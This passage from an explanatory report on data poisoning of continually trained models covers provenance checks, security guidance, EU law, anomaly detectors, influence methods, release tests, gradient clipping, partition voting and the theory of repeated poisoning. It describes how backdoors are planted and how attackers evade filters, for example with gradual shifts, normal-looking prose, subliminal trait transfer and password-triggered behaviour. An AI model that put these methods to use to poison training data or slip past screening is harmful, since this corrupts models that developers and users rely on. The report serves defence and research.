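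The method is also poorly suited to continual learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that it does not apply to online or reinforcement learning, where the developer does not fully know the data before training begins. The method also requires the developer to show the auditor confidential data, code and weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it, so they could remove the need to disclose training data. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to build prototypes that prove how a model was trained. In one system, ZkAudit, the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request further facts about either. Even a perfect proof would establish only which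 data the developer used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes verifying training as hollow without credible claims about the data.

### A genuine source with bad intentions

Provenance checks can show where training data came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but they can't guarantee that it is honest or correct. The developer may know that the article came from the hospital's real website, that nobody has changed it since it left the site, and which version of the model learned from it. The dose may still be wrong, because an employee altered it or because the hospital made a mistake. Similarly, the thumbs-up may come from a real customer whom somebody paid to approve the answer.

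A developer can check the dose against other medical sources, but the rating is harder to check because it expresses an opinion. Provenance checks would have accepted every poisoned rating in the MIT experiments. They would also have accepted the false article about hot-dog-eating reporters, because it came from its real author.

Provenance is more useful once the developer has some other reason for suspicion. If one article on a website turns out to be malicious, the developer can use the records to find every other item from that site. The developer can also limit how much any one source contributes, which forces an attacker to acquire more sources. Provenance records help with statistical screening too, since a group of ratings may look unusual only when the developer knows which accounts sent them.

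### Fresh data and fixed hashes

A published list of hashes covers only content that existed when the list was made. This works for an archive of photographs, but a continually trained model needs today's articles and ratings. A developer can hash new items on arrival to detect later tampering, but the hash doesn't show whether the content was trustworthy to begin with. According to the NSA guidance, data crawled directly from the web has no original, curated version to hash and no trusted curator to spot malicious edits.

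One compromise is to delay the use of new data. Like Carlini and colleagues, the NSA favours holding back Wikipedia's snapshots for review, and it supports any reasonable method that lengthens the time an attacker must keep control of the data. The NSA concedes that the review relies on reviewers recognising malicious edits, which is difficult if an edit looks valid to a person.

The same idea could apply to ratings. Suppose a company finds half of the remaining fake accounts every two days. If it held all ratings for a week and then discarded those from accounts it had caught, it would remove about 91% of the fake ratings. But with Composer's five-hour update cycle, the ratings would by then describe a version more than 30 updates old, and training on stale data has its own risks. Waiting also wouldn't remove ratings from fake accounts that the company never detects.

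Developers can also give more weight to sources with a good record. An attack then takes more time and resources, because a new website or account has little influence. However, an attacker can behave well for months to build a reputation and then exploit it, or can buy a respected domain that has expired. Honest newcomers also get little weight, even though they may be the first to report something new.

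The NSA guidance describes developers' own judgements about which domains to trust as ad hoc and insufficient, and favours consensus across websites. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to corrupt many sites instead of one, but could also create many sites, as the Pravda network's publishers did, so the developer has to check that the sites are independent. Consensus also lags behind new information. When a regulator changes the recommended dose of a drug, the correct figure may at first appear on one website while hundreds still give the old one.

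The closest equivalent for ratings is to check that each account belongs to a different person. Otherwise, one person can run a thousand accounts. If the developer accepted no more than five ratings from each verified person per update, an attacker would need 200 people to supply the 1,000 poisoned ratings used in some of the MIT tests. Recruiting that many would be hard for someone working alone, but easier for a company that can pay people or a group with a shared cause.

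Verifying identities also has drawbacks. Some honest users will stop rating answers if they have to show identification, which leaves fewer ratings to outweigh the attacker's. The developer must also protect the identity records it collects, and verified people can rent out their accounts. The developer or a contractor usually already knows who the paid raters are, so verifying them mainly prevents one person from working under several names. A verified rater can still deliberately choose the worse answer.

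### How complete the records are

Public evidence about record-keeping comes mostly from openly shared datasets and models. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 widely used fine-tuning collections. More than 70% of the licences on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and datasets, were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% fell into a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and many were too permissive.

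A licence is one of the simplest facts to copy from one site to another, so errors in it suggest that less visible facts, such as who edited the text, are no more reliable. A wrong licence does not mean that a dataset is poisoned, however. The researchers filled many of the gaps by hand. By searching papers, code repositories and dataset pages, they cut the share of datasets with an unspecified licence from over 72% to 30%. That much work would be difficult to repeat for a feed that changes every day.

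Records for models are even less complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 7.1% declared their training datasets and 29.6% named the model they started from. These figures may not represent the models people actually use, since only 7.7% of those examined had received even one "like" from a user. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cautions that the few models that declare their data may not be typical either. A declaration is also much weaker than a hash, because it names a dataset without identifying its exact contents.

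Tools for stronger records exist. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released the first stable version of a library for signing models. It builds on Sigstore, a service that many open-source projects use to sign software. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* finds that research on data lineage has moved from editable logs towards records that anyone can verify cryptographically. That finding describes published research, not how many companies keep such records for their live feeds.

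### The 2025 security guidance

The NSA wrote its guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the agencies released it on 22 May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance, but there are no penalties for ignoring it.

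Its most relevant recommendation for continual learning is that developers retest a system whenever they add new data or user feedback, and protect that feedback as carefully as any other training data. It also advises checking the database's certificate at the start of every training run. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database.

Two other pieces of advice in the NSA guidance are less sound for the attacks described in earlier sections. The guidance treats gradual change as probably natural drift and abrupt change as probably an attack, but an attacker who poisons each update slightly would also cause gradual change, as the Boiling Frog attack on network monitors did. The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison. This should help when the clean data contradict the poison, but extra clean data did little to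 weaken the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these practices for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A general coding assistant like Composer does not become high-risk just because it keeps learning.

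The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to have appropriate practices for collecting data, recording their origin, and labelling, cleaning and updating them. Developers must also examine the data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article does not prescribe hashes, signatures or any other technique.

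The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components. For systems that continue to learn after release, a separate clause requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. The clause doesn't mention attackers, but it could limit their effect because such loops can also amplify repeated poisoning.

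Neither article applies yet. The amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It also lets some systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. This option covers only cybersecurity, so the clause on feedback loops, which comes under robustness, presumably still applies to those systems.

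High-risk systems put on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended exemption does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, a company could release a system before the deadline and keep training it on new data for years without complying with either article.

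## Screening training data for anomalies

Provenance records cannot show whether a genuine source has supplied honest data, so developers also examine the data itself. Anomaly screening removes statistically unusual items before the model trains on them. The simplest detectors compare items with one another, while more complex ones train a model on the suspect data and examine the result.

### Distance from a centre

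A basic detector turns each item into a vector, a list of numbers such as how often each word occurs in an email. It averages the vectors in each class, for instance all the emails marked as spam, to find the centre of the class. Every item then gets a score:

s(x, y) = ‖ x − μ_y ‖

Here x is the item's vector, y is its class, μ_y is the centre of that class, and the bars mean the length of the difference. The developer discards the highest-scoring items, perhaps the 5% of each class furthest from its centre.

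*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) compares this filter with four others. The first measures distance only along the line between two classes' centres, because that direction matters most for telling the classes apart. The second removes items far from their nearest neighbours. The third removes items that don't share the main patterns of variation in the data, and the fourth removes items that a model trained on the whole dataset fits badly.

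All five filters are based on the assumption that poisoned data must look unusual to have much effect. This is plausible if the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, but less so for a backdoor, since the only odd thing about a poisoned document may be one short phrase.

### Traces inside the model

A trigger that hardly shows in an item may show clearly in the values a neural network computes from it, because the network has learned to rely on the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a detector on this idea. The developer trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations that each item produces in one of the later layers. Within each class, the developer subtracts the average activations and finds the direction v in which the remainder varies most. Each item's score is:

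τᵢ = [ ( R(xᵢ) − R̄ ) · v ]²

R(xᵢ) is the list of activations for item i, and R̄ is the class average. If the poisoned items differ enough from the clean ones, they cause much of the variation along v and get high scores. The developer estimates the largest number of poisoned items a class could contain, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring items, and retrains the network from scratch.

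Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Adding 250 poisoned pictures to one class made the network misclassify about 90% of test pictures containing the trigger. In many cases the detector removed all the poison, and the retrained network's error rate on pictures with the trigger came within 1% of a clean network's. The same score did not work when applied to raw pixels.

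The 250 pictures were about 5% of their class, which made them much easier to find than 250 items in a million. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if:

‖ μ_clean − μ_poison ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The left side is the squared distance between the groups' average activations, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction, and ε is the share of the data that is poisoned. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned and about 155σ apart when 250 items in a million are, so it is much harder to meet when poison is rare. The method may still work when the gap is smaller.

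Screening can also fail when poison is common. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures that are correctly labelled and do not show the trigger. In each test, 100 of 800 pictures were poisoned, and the detector could flag 135. The researchers also specified which class it should examine. It found no poison in most tests, although picking 135 pictures at random would have found about 17 poisoned ones.

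Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reason in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that a network puts clean and poisoned items in the same class for different reasons, so their activations should form two clusters. Their method compresses the activations from the last hidden layer to ten numbers per item, then divides each class into two groups of similar items.

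The procedure produces two groups even if the class is clean, so the developer needs another test to tell whether either group is poisoned. The most reliable test in the study was to train a new model without the suspect group and have it classify that group. The new model gives most clean items their recorded label, but puts most poisoned items in the class they came from.

This method found nearly all the poisoned items in datasets of handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. However, Chen and colleagues had poisoned at least 10% of each class they attacked, and sometimes as much as a third. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that clean and poisoned items may not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

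The test can also raise false alarms. A version that needs less computation measures how cleanly the two groups separate and treats a high score as a sign of poison. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean pictures scored at least as high as sets containing pictures with a trigger. The study used triggers that researchers had discovered in ordinary models, so it is better evidence about false alarms than about how much planted poison the test would miss.

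Both detectors also work one class at a time. Web documents and chatbot answers don't come with such classes, so a developer would have to group them some other way, and the result would depend on the grouping.

### What an item does to the model

A developer can instead test whether training on an item makes the model worse. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tried this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) on SpamBayes, a filter that an organisation might retrain every week on its incoming mail. Their simulated attacker sent spam full of ordinary words, which taught the filter to treat those words as signs of spam. When such messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

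The Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) defence tests each new message before the spam filter learns from it. The developer draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from existing mail, trains the filter on the 20 messages with and without the new one, and compares the errors on the test messages. After repeating this five times with different draws, the developer rejects the new message if it increased errors too much on average.

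In a small experiment, RONI rejected every attack message and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those values separated the two groups.

RONI failed when the attacker wanted to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The poisoned emails contained words likely to appear in the bid, and the test mail included nothing similar enough to reveal the damage. Testing on trusted data has the same weakness against backdoors, because the developer doesn't know which trigger to include.

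RONI also relies on a single message having a visible effect, as it does in a training set of 20. One document has almost no measurable effect on a large language model, and nobody could afford to retrain such a model once for every document. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a language model, the influence of training item xᵢ on a completion c to a prompt p is approximately:

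I(xᵢ) ≈ ∇log π(c | p, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇log π(xᵢ | θ)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Without H⁻¹, the expression is the inner product that measured how approving an answer to one prompt affects another prompt. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, a large positive value means that giving the item more weight in training would make the completion more likely. The developer ranks all the training items by this value and inspects or removes the highest. This requires choosing a prompt and completion to investigate, so the developer must already suspect what the attacker wants.

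### 250 poisoned items in a million

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if poison is rare. Suppose an update contains a million items, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poison while wrongly flagging 1% of the clean items. It flags about 238 poisoned items and 9,998 clean ones, or roughly 10,235 in total. The share of flagged items that are poisoned is:

0.95 × 250 / ( 0.95 × 250 + 0.01 × 999,750 ) ≈ 2.3%

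If 10% of the data were poisoned, as in some of the clustering experiments, about 91% of the flagged items would be poisoned. At the lower rate, half the flags would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one clean item in 4,200.

Checking the flagged items by hand would take about 170 hours at a minute each. Finishing within Composer's five-hour cycle would require 34 people working without a break. The developer could instead discard all the flagged items and lose only 1% of the clean data, but 12 or 13 poisoned items per update would still get through. After 20 updates, the model would have trained on about 250 of them.

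This calculation assumes that the attacker sends 250 new poisoned items with each update and that the detector's error rates stay the same. An attacker who learns what the detector misses could send only that kind of poison and get all 250 items through in one update. If the detector improves or the developer blocks the source, the total grows more slowly.

It also assumes that old poison keeps its full effect. If each update removed 10% of the effect of earlier poison, the accumulated effect after 20 updates would equal that of about 110 fresh items, and it would never exceed that of 125. If each update removed only 0.1%, the accumulated effect after 20 updates would equal that of about 248. Souly and colleagues planted simple backdoors with 250 documents within a single training run, not a dozen at a time between updates, so 250 is not a general threshold for success.

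A second detector reduces false alarms but lets more poison through. If it has the same error rates as the first, makes its mistakes independently and examines only the items the first one flagged, about 69% of the items flagged by both are poisoned. Discarding only those items keeps nearly all the clean data, but about 24 poisoned items get through in each update, and 250 accumulate in about ten updates. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a two-stage filter of this kind for models that summarise documents. The filter averages each training item's influence over 1,000 clean documents, then checks the meaning of the most influential items.

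### Attackers who plan for the filter

An attacker who knows that a filter exists can design poison to pass it. Koh and colleagues tested such attacks against five filters, each of which removed 5% of every class. Adding 3% poison raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

Broadly, the attackers looked for the most damaging data that the filter would accept. They also coordinated the poisoned items so that each looked normal beside the others. Anomaly detectors work best on errors that arise independently, such as faulty measurements, and an attacker has no reason to produce such errors.

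With the distance filter, stronger regularisation generally increased the damage in the experiments, although a developer might expect it to limit the effect of a few bad items. Regularisation here was a penalty that keeps the model's weights small, and strengthening it made the model less able to fit both the poison and the clean data.

These attackers had the unusual advantages of knowing the clean training data, the test data and the training method, and of targeting simple linear classifiers. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attackers expected, removing badly fitted items greatly reduced the damage. The other filters worked little better in that case.

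Defenders can reply that a filter is still useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. Koh and colleagues found that their filters stopped all the older attacks they tested, which other researchers had designed without considering filters. An attacker facing a filter has to learn how it works, give up the most extreme items or supply more data. In the base-rate example, the attacker has to submit 5,000 poisoned items to get 250 through. In the earlier one-number illustration, halving the distance the screen allowed would have halved how far a sustained attack could move the model.

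Screening out extreme data is a convincing defence when poison has to be extreme to work. A filter for random text would probably catch the documents that taught models to produce gibberish. But a believable false news story or a piece of insecure code can look normal, so screening for extremes does little to stop it.

Repeated updates also let an attacker poison a model gradually instead of using extreme data. Pang and colleagues tested their accumulative attack on an image classifier against four anomaly detectors. All four scored images from the attack's long preparatory phase as more normal than images from an ordinary attack that did its damage at once.

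### Poison in ordinary-looking text

Recent tests on language-model data suggest that filters often miss poison written in normal prose. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of three text anomaly detectors, and of a language model that judged quality, on crowdsourced examples. The researchers ran the detectors on the instructions, the responses and the two together. Most configurations detected no poison.

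The best detector configuration had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. Even this configuration missed most of the poisoned examples, which were relevant, well written and free of harmful content.

Influence estimates did better when the target of the poisoning was known. *f-INE* (2025) poisoned LIMA, a small instruction dataset, to make a model more negative about Joe Biden or abortion, then used test questions about Biden to rank the training items by influence. The top fifth contained more than 60% of the poisoned instructions about him, compared with 44% for an earlier method, LESS, and an expected 20% for a random ranking. A developer would first have had to guess that Biden was the target, and after discarding that fifth would still have trained on more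 than a third of the poisoned instructions about him.

Preference data poses a similar problem. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the preferred answers in existing datasets so that they mentioned a chosen company or group. The poisoned answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning, so the researchers consider detection ineffective against this attack. They contrast it with an earlier attack that inserted an artificial trigger word, which a developer could find easily. Their evidence is this similarity, which is weaker than a comparison of many detectors on the same data.

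Traits that pass between models through unrelated text pose the strongest challenge to data-level screening. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted this effect, known as subliminal learning, into a poisoning attack. Subliminal learning generally required the two models to share a base model, but they report that their attack works regardless of which model writes the data and which trains on it. The attack survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every item. They also used it to plant behaviour that appeared only after a password.

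Draganov and colleagues claim that a defender cannot filter out the poison even if they know exactly how the attacker placed it in the dataset. Eleven failed defences do not prove that every filter will fail, but paraphrasing is a demanding test because it changes the wording of every item. If the trait survives paraphrasing, a search for suspicious phrases is unlikely to find it.

Tracing the trait back to particular training items is not an easy solution. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tests data attribution, the family of methods that includes influence functions, and the answer in its title is "Not Reliably". Draganov and colleagues recommend also inspecting the model's internal workings and auditing it after training.

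### Screening ratings

A thumbs-up gives a text filter little to examine, so the useful evidence is in the prompts and the pattern of ratings across accounts. A developer could look for accounts that rate far more often than others, repeatedly raise one obscure subject, or approve the same claim within a short time. The checks on voters in *Leaderboard Hacking* are based on similar reasoning.

Influence tests could also work on groups of ratings. A single rating may change a model too little to measure, but a developer could train small trial versions with and without all the ratings from a suspicious group of accounts. The trusted test would have to cover the subject under attack, or the trial would fail for the same reason that RONI missed the attack on a competitor's bid.

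Unusual ratings can also be sincere. A group of nurses might all reject a piece of outdated advice on the same day because they have read a new guideline. Their accounts would look coordinated, and removing their ratings would discard feedback from the people who know the subject best.

### When normal data keep changing

Anomaly screening needs a standard of normal data, and in continual learning that standard goes out of date. A fixed screen rejects clean data that has changed since the standard was set, while a screen updated along with the model can come to accept poisoned data as normal.

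The comparison data may also be poisoned already. Nelson and colleagues drew RONI's training and test messages from mail the organisation had previously received. After months of retraining, that mail could include attack messages that earlier checks had missed, and RONI would then test new mail partly against those messages. Chen and colleagues' clustering method needs no trusted data, but a developer who uses group size to identify the poison must assume that the attacker supplied the smaller group.

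Pawlak and colleagues point out that standard filters expect only a small fraction of the data to be poisoned, but one supplier may provide all the data for a small task. The filters' assumption can therefore fail for a single update even if it holds for the model's training data as a whole. If every item is poisoned in the same way, none stands out. If a few clean items remain, the filter may remove them as outliers.

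A filter can also miss poisoned data because of when it arrives. Koh and colleagues describe a 2008 method that looks for abnormal data that appears only in short periods of a long training history. The method suits brief attacks, but an attacker who adds a little poisoned data to every update leaves no clean period for comparison.

A trusted reference set provides a firmer standard but is expensive to build and maintain. A developer with a set large enough to represent everything the model needs to learn could train on it alone. A small set may not cover new or uncommon subjects, and Koh and colleagues leave open whether it can stop attackers without rejecting too much honest data.

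Those rejections are seldom spread evenly. Suppose 1,000 of the million items in an update are in a rarely used language, and the detector wrongly flags half of them. These 500 mistakes are only 5% of the false alarms in the base-rate example, so the overall false-alarm rate of 1% would not reveal the problem. After many updates, the model could become noticeably worse in that language without any poisoning. Composer's filter for broken tool calls showed the same danger.

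An attacker can deliberately make a filter reject honest data. Nelson and colleagues describe an earlier attack on Autograph, a system that learns rules for blocking network worms from suspicious traffic. The attacker first behaved suspiciously enough for Autograph to start learning from the attacker's traffic, then sent traffic that resembled legitimate use. Autograph learned to block the legitimate traffic too. An attacker could try the same against a training filter by sending obvious poison that shares a subject or style with honest data, so that the filter removes both.

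## Testing, limiting and reversing updates

Some poisoned data will pass provenance checks and anomaly screening, so developers also need defences that act on the update. They can test a new version before releasing it, limit how much any contributor can change the model, and undo an update that turns out to be harmful.

### Comparing a new version with old ones

In a release test, the developer runs the new version on a trusted reference set and compares its score with an earlier version's, much as Cursor checks each Composer checkpoint for regressions. Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss damage spread over many updates, as in the one-number illustration.

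Suppose the developer blocks any version that scores more than 1 percentage point below its predecessor on a 2,000-question reference set. An attacker's poisoned data lowers the score by 0.2 points per update, so every version passes, even though the total loss reaches 6 points after 30 updates. If the developer also compares each version with a fixed early one and allows a total loss of 3 points, the sixteenth poisoned update fails. On Composer's five-hour cycle, sixteen updates take a little over three days.

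A stricter limit on each step would not help much, because chance also moves the scores. If exactly one of two consecutive versions answers correctly on 4% of the 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about √(0.04/2,000), or 0.45 points. A loss of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from that noise, and the developer would need about 40,000 questions for the loss to be twice the standard error. After 30 updates, the first and last versions might differ in this way on 15% of the questions, which raises the standard error to 0.87 points, but the accumulated 6-point loss is about seven times as large.

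Comparison with a fixed early version can also miss poisoning. If better training adds 0.3 points per update while poison removes 0.2, the total score keeps rising and neither comparison detects the loss. Separate scores for each subject would reveal the loss if it is concentrated in one subject. The early version must also be free of poison, and the reference questions must stay out of the training data. Cursor failed to ensure the latter when a snapshot of its own code entered Grok 4.5's training data.

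Han, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, point out that many continual-learning methods restrict access to data from earlier tasks, to save memory or protect privacy, and so cannot track performance on each task. They exploited this in image classifiers by poisoning a new task to damage one chosen earlier task. A developer who must delete old training data could still keep a small test for each old task.

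Release tests can reveal a changed output if the reference set covers the subject, but they will normally miss a backdoor, because the developer doesn't know its trigger. A changed objective may appear only as a slight tendency across many kinds of task. Suppose a coding model used to recommend one vendor in 10% of cases and now does so in 13%, and the developer runs 50 tests in each of 40 kinds of task. Within one kind of task, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, so the 3-point rise could easily be chance. Across all 2,000 tests, the standard error is 0.67 points, and the rise is more than four times as large.

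### Limiting each contributor's influence

Caps limit the influence of any one user or source, however much data they send. If a developer averages each account's ratings, which lie between −1 and 1, and then averages the results over N accounts, m dishonest accounts can shift the final figure by at most 2m/N compared with honest behaviour. Fifty dishonest accounts among 10,000 can therefore shift it by at most 0.01, whether each sends one rating or a thousand.

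The drawback is that an honest expert who rates hundreds of answers has no more influence than a casual visitor. The guarantee also covers only the overall average. If only 100 accounts rate answers on an obscure subject, the same 50 dishonest accounts could make up half of them. The guarantee also applies to accounts rather than people, so it depends on the identity checks described earlier.

Gradient clipping applies a similar cap to each training item. An item's gradient g is the slope of its loss, and it determines how strongly the item pushes the weights. Clipping replaces it with:

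g′ = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Clipping limits the length of each item's gradient to C. In a training step that averages the gradients of B items and has step size η, m poisoned items can change the weight update by at most 2ηmC/B. For example, five poisoned items with gradients of length 200, all pointing the same way, would add a vector of length 1 to the average gradient over a batch of 1,000. Clipping with C = 1 reduces that length to 0.005.

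Developers of language models commonly clip gradients by averaging them first and then shortening the result if it is too long. This limits the size of the whole step but leaves the poison's share of it unchanged. Clipping each item's gradient before averaging limits the influence of any single item, but it takes more computation and slows the learning of correct facts that contradict the model, because these also produce large gradients. It does little against poison whose gradients are of ordinary size, and because the limit applies to each step separately, the effects of poison can still add up over many steps.

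If the developer also adds random noise to the clipped gradients, training can satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one item affects the result. With a privacy parameter of 1, one item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, about 2.7. For ten items the limit rises to e¹⁰, about 22,000, which is too high to guarantee much.

### Separate models and a vote

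Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2020, gives a firmer guarantee for classifiers. The developer uses a hash of each item to assign it to one of k groups, trains a separate model on each group, and lets the models vote on every answer. Adding or removing one training item affects only one model. At worst this takes one vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, so r such changes cannot alter the result if:

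n₁ − n₂ > 2r

Here n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the two leading answers. If 81 of 101 models choose one answer and 20 choose another, 30 additions cannot change the outcome, whatever they contain.

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, so accuracy suffers. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could certify the answers for at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 added items, but on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are harder to classify, they could do so against only nine. The developer also has to run k models for every answer. For a chatbot, the models would have to vote on something other than whole replies, since two good replies rarely have the same wording.

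Continual learning weakens the guarantee further, because r includes all the poison the models have ever absorbed. An attacker who sends 250 items could affect all 101 models in a single update. Assigning accounts instead of items to groups would help, because if an account's data always goes to the same model, an attacker with five accounts can influence at most five votes, no matter how many updates the attack lasts.

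### When a constant share of updates carries poison

Most of these limits concern one update or one dataset. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, examine what a developer can guarantee over an endless series. They call each new batch of data a task, and the model trains on task t by this rule:

θₜ = argmin over θ of [ L(θ; Dₜ) + ½ (θ − θₜ₋₁)ᵀ Hₜ (θ − θₜ₋₁) ]

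This update rule replaces the single number λ from the first section with the matrix Hₜ, so the developer can resist movement more strongly in some directions than in others. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the last term is a weighted squared distance.

Hu and Duan treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker, who knows the current model and dataset, alters the data to increase the excess risk, which is the extra loss the model incurs across all tasks compared with the best possible model. The developer chooses Hₜ to keep this risk low. A defence succeeds if the excess risk converges to zero as the number of tasks, T, grows.

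The answer depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large the changes are, and whether they are "shifted", meaning they push in a consistent direction on average. Changes that average zero only add noise. The table lists the four classes of attack. "Unlimited" means the attacker's budget per task grows at least in proportion to T.

| Tasks poisoned | Size of the changes | Consistent direction | What the developer can guarantee |
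|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | No convergence |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No convergence |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Convergence, if the developer compares consecutive updates |
| A constant share | Limited | No | Convergence, and faster with a specially chosen Hₜ |

A model with one weight is enough to prove the first row. Let the correct weight be 0, and suppose the attacker shifts the data in every task by the same amount, Δ. The new weight is a blend of the old weight and the data:

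θₜ = cₜ · θₜ₋₁ + (1 − cₜ) · (noise + Δ)

The developer sets cₜ, between 0 and 1, by choosing the penalty. A heavier penalty keeps more of the old weight. Averaging out the noise and applying the rule T times gives:

average θ_T = Δ + (c₁ · c₂ · … · c_T) · (θ₀ − Δ)

No series of penalties can stop the attacker and still let training succeed. If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the model ends up at Δ, where the attacker wants it. Otherwise, part of the model's starting error never goes away, so training would fail even without an attacker.

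In the proof, every task is poisoned, which is the extreme case of poisoning a constant share of tasks. If each task carried the shift with probability q and the developer could not tell which ones did, then by the same algebra the model would end up at qΔ on average. An attacker who poisoned a tenth of the updates would still move the model a tenth of the way to Δ.

Averaging helps the developer when the noise has no consistent direction. After T tasks, the remaining error from the noise can shrink roughly in proportion to M/T, where M is the attacker's budget per task. This ratio goes to zero if M stays fixed but not if M grows as fast as T, which explains the difference between the second and fourth rows.

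The theorem shows that for some learning problems, a defender who relies only on the penalty cannot guarantee convergence. This is a narrower result than the abstract's "no defense succeeds". Hu and Duan explain that a poisoned shift can look statistically identical to a legitimate change in the data. A developer with a trusted reference set has information that the defender in the proof lacks, and might be able to measure the shift directly.

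### Comparing consecutive updates

For the third row, Hu and Duan point out that an unusually large change to the model may come from a poisoned task, or from a clean task correcting a model that earlier poison had displaced. A developer who rejects every such update could therefore block corrections as well as attacks.

Their check compares the last two movements in a way that removes the influence of everything before them. With one weight and a constant c, it reduces to this score:

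dₜ = | (θₜ − θₜ₋₁) − c · (θₜ₋₁ − θₜ₋₂) | / (1 − c)

Suppose earlier poison has left the model at 2, honest data average 0, and c is 0.9. Two honest tasks move the model to 1.8 and then 1.62, and the score is |−0.18 + 0.18|/0.1 = 0. If the second task is poisoned and its data average 3, the model instead moves from 1.8 to 1.92, which is a smaller movement than the honest one, but the score is |0.12 + 0.18|/0.1 = 3.

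Substituting the blending rule into the formula shows that the score is the difference between the averages of the two latest tasks. When the score is far above its recent level, the developer discards both updates and returns to the version before them, because the developer cannot tell from the score which task was bad. Hu and Duan prove that if only K tasks are poisoned, the final excess risk is at most proportional to K²/T. If K grows in proportion to T, this bound also grows, so it no longer guarantees a low risk.

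The one-weight version also shows how an attacker could avoid the check. If every task carries the same shift, the shift cancels out of the difference between consecutive tasks. An attacker who starts with a tiny shift and increases it by 0.1 per task adds only 0.1 to each score, which is the same strategy as Boiling Frog. An attacker could also set off the check on purpose by putting blatant poison in every third task, which could make the developer lose two updates out of three.

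### Resisting noise in the weakest directions

If an attacker adds to every task a limited amount of noise with no consistent direction, discarding poisoned updates would leave nothing to learn from. Hu and Duan instead adjust Hₜ. The attacker does the most damage by concentrating the noise in the direction to which the model is most sensitive, so the developer increases the penalty in such directions until the same amount of noise does equal harm in each.

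With an existing choice of Hₜ, the error caused by the attacker falls in proportion to 1/T, but one very sensitive direction can determine its size. With the new choice, its size depends on a combination of the protected directions. In the case Hu and Duan analyse, the error still falls as 1/T, so the new choice makes it smaller but doesn't improve the rate at which it falls as T grows.

### Experiments on pictures

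Hu and Duan tested both defences on image classifiers. They divided 50,000 training pictures into 100 tasks and poisoned ten of the tasks. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a large pretrained network turned each picture into 768 numbers, and only a linear layer on top of it kept learning. The attacker added 10 to each number. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch.

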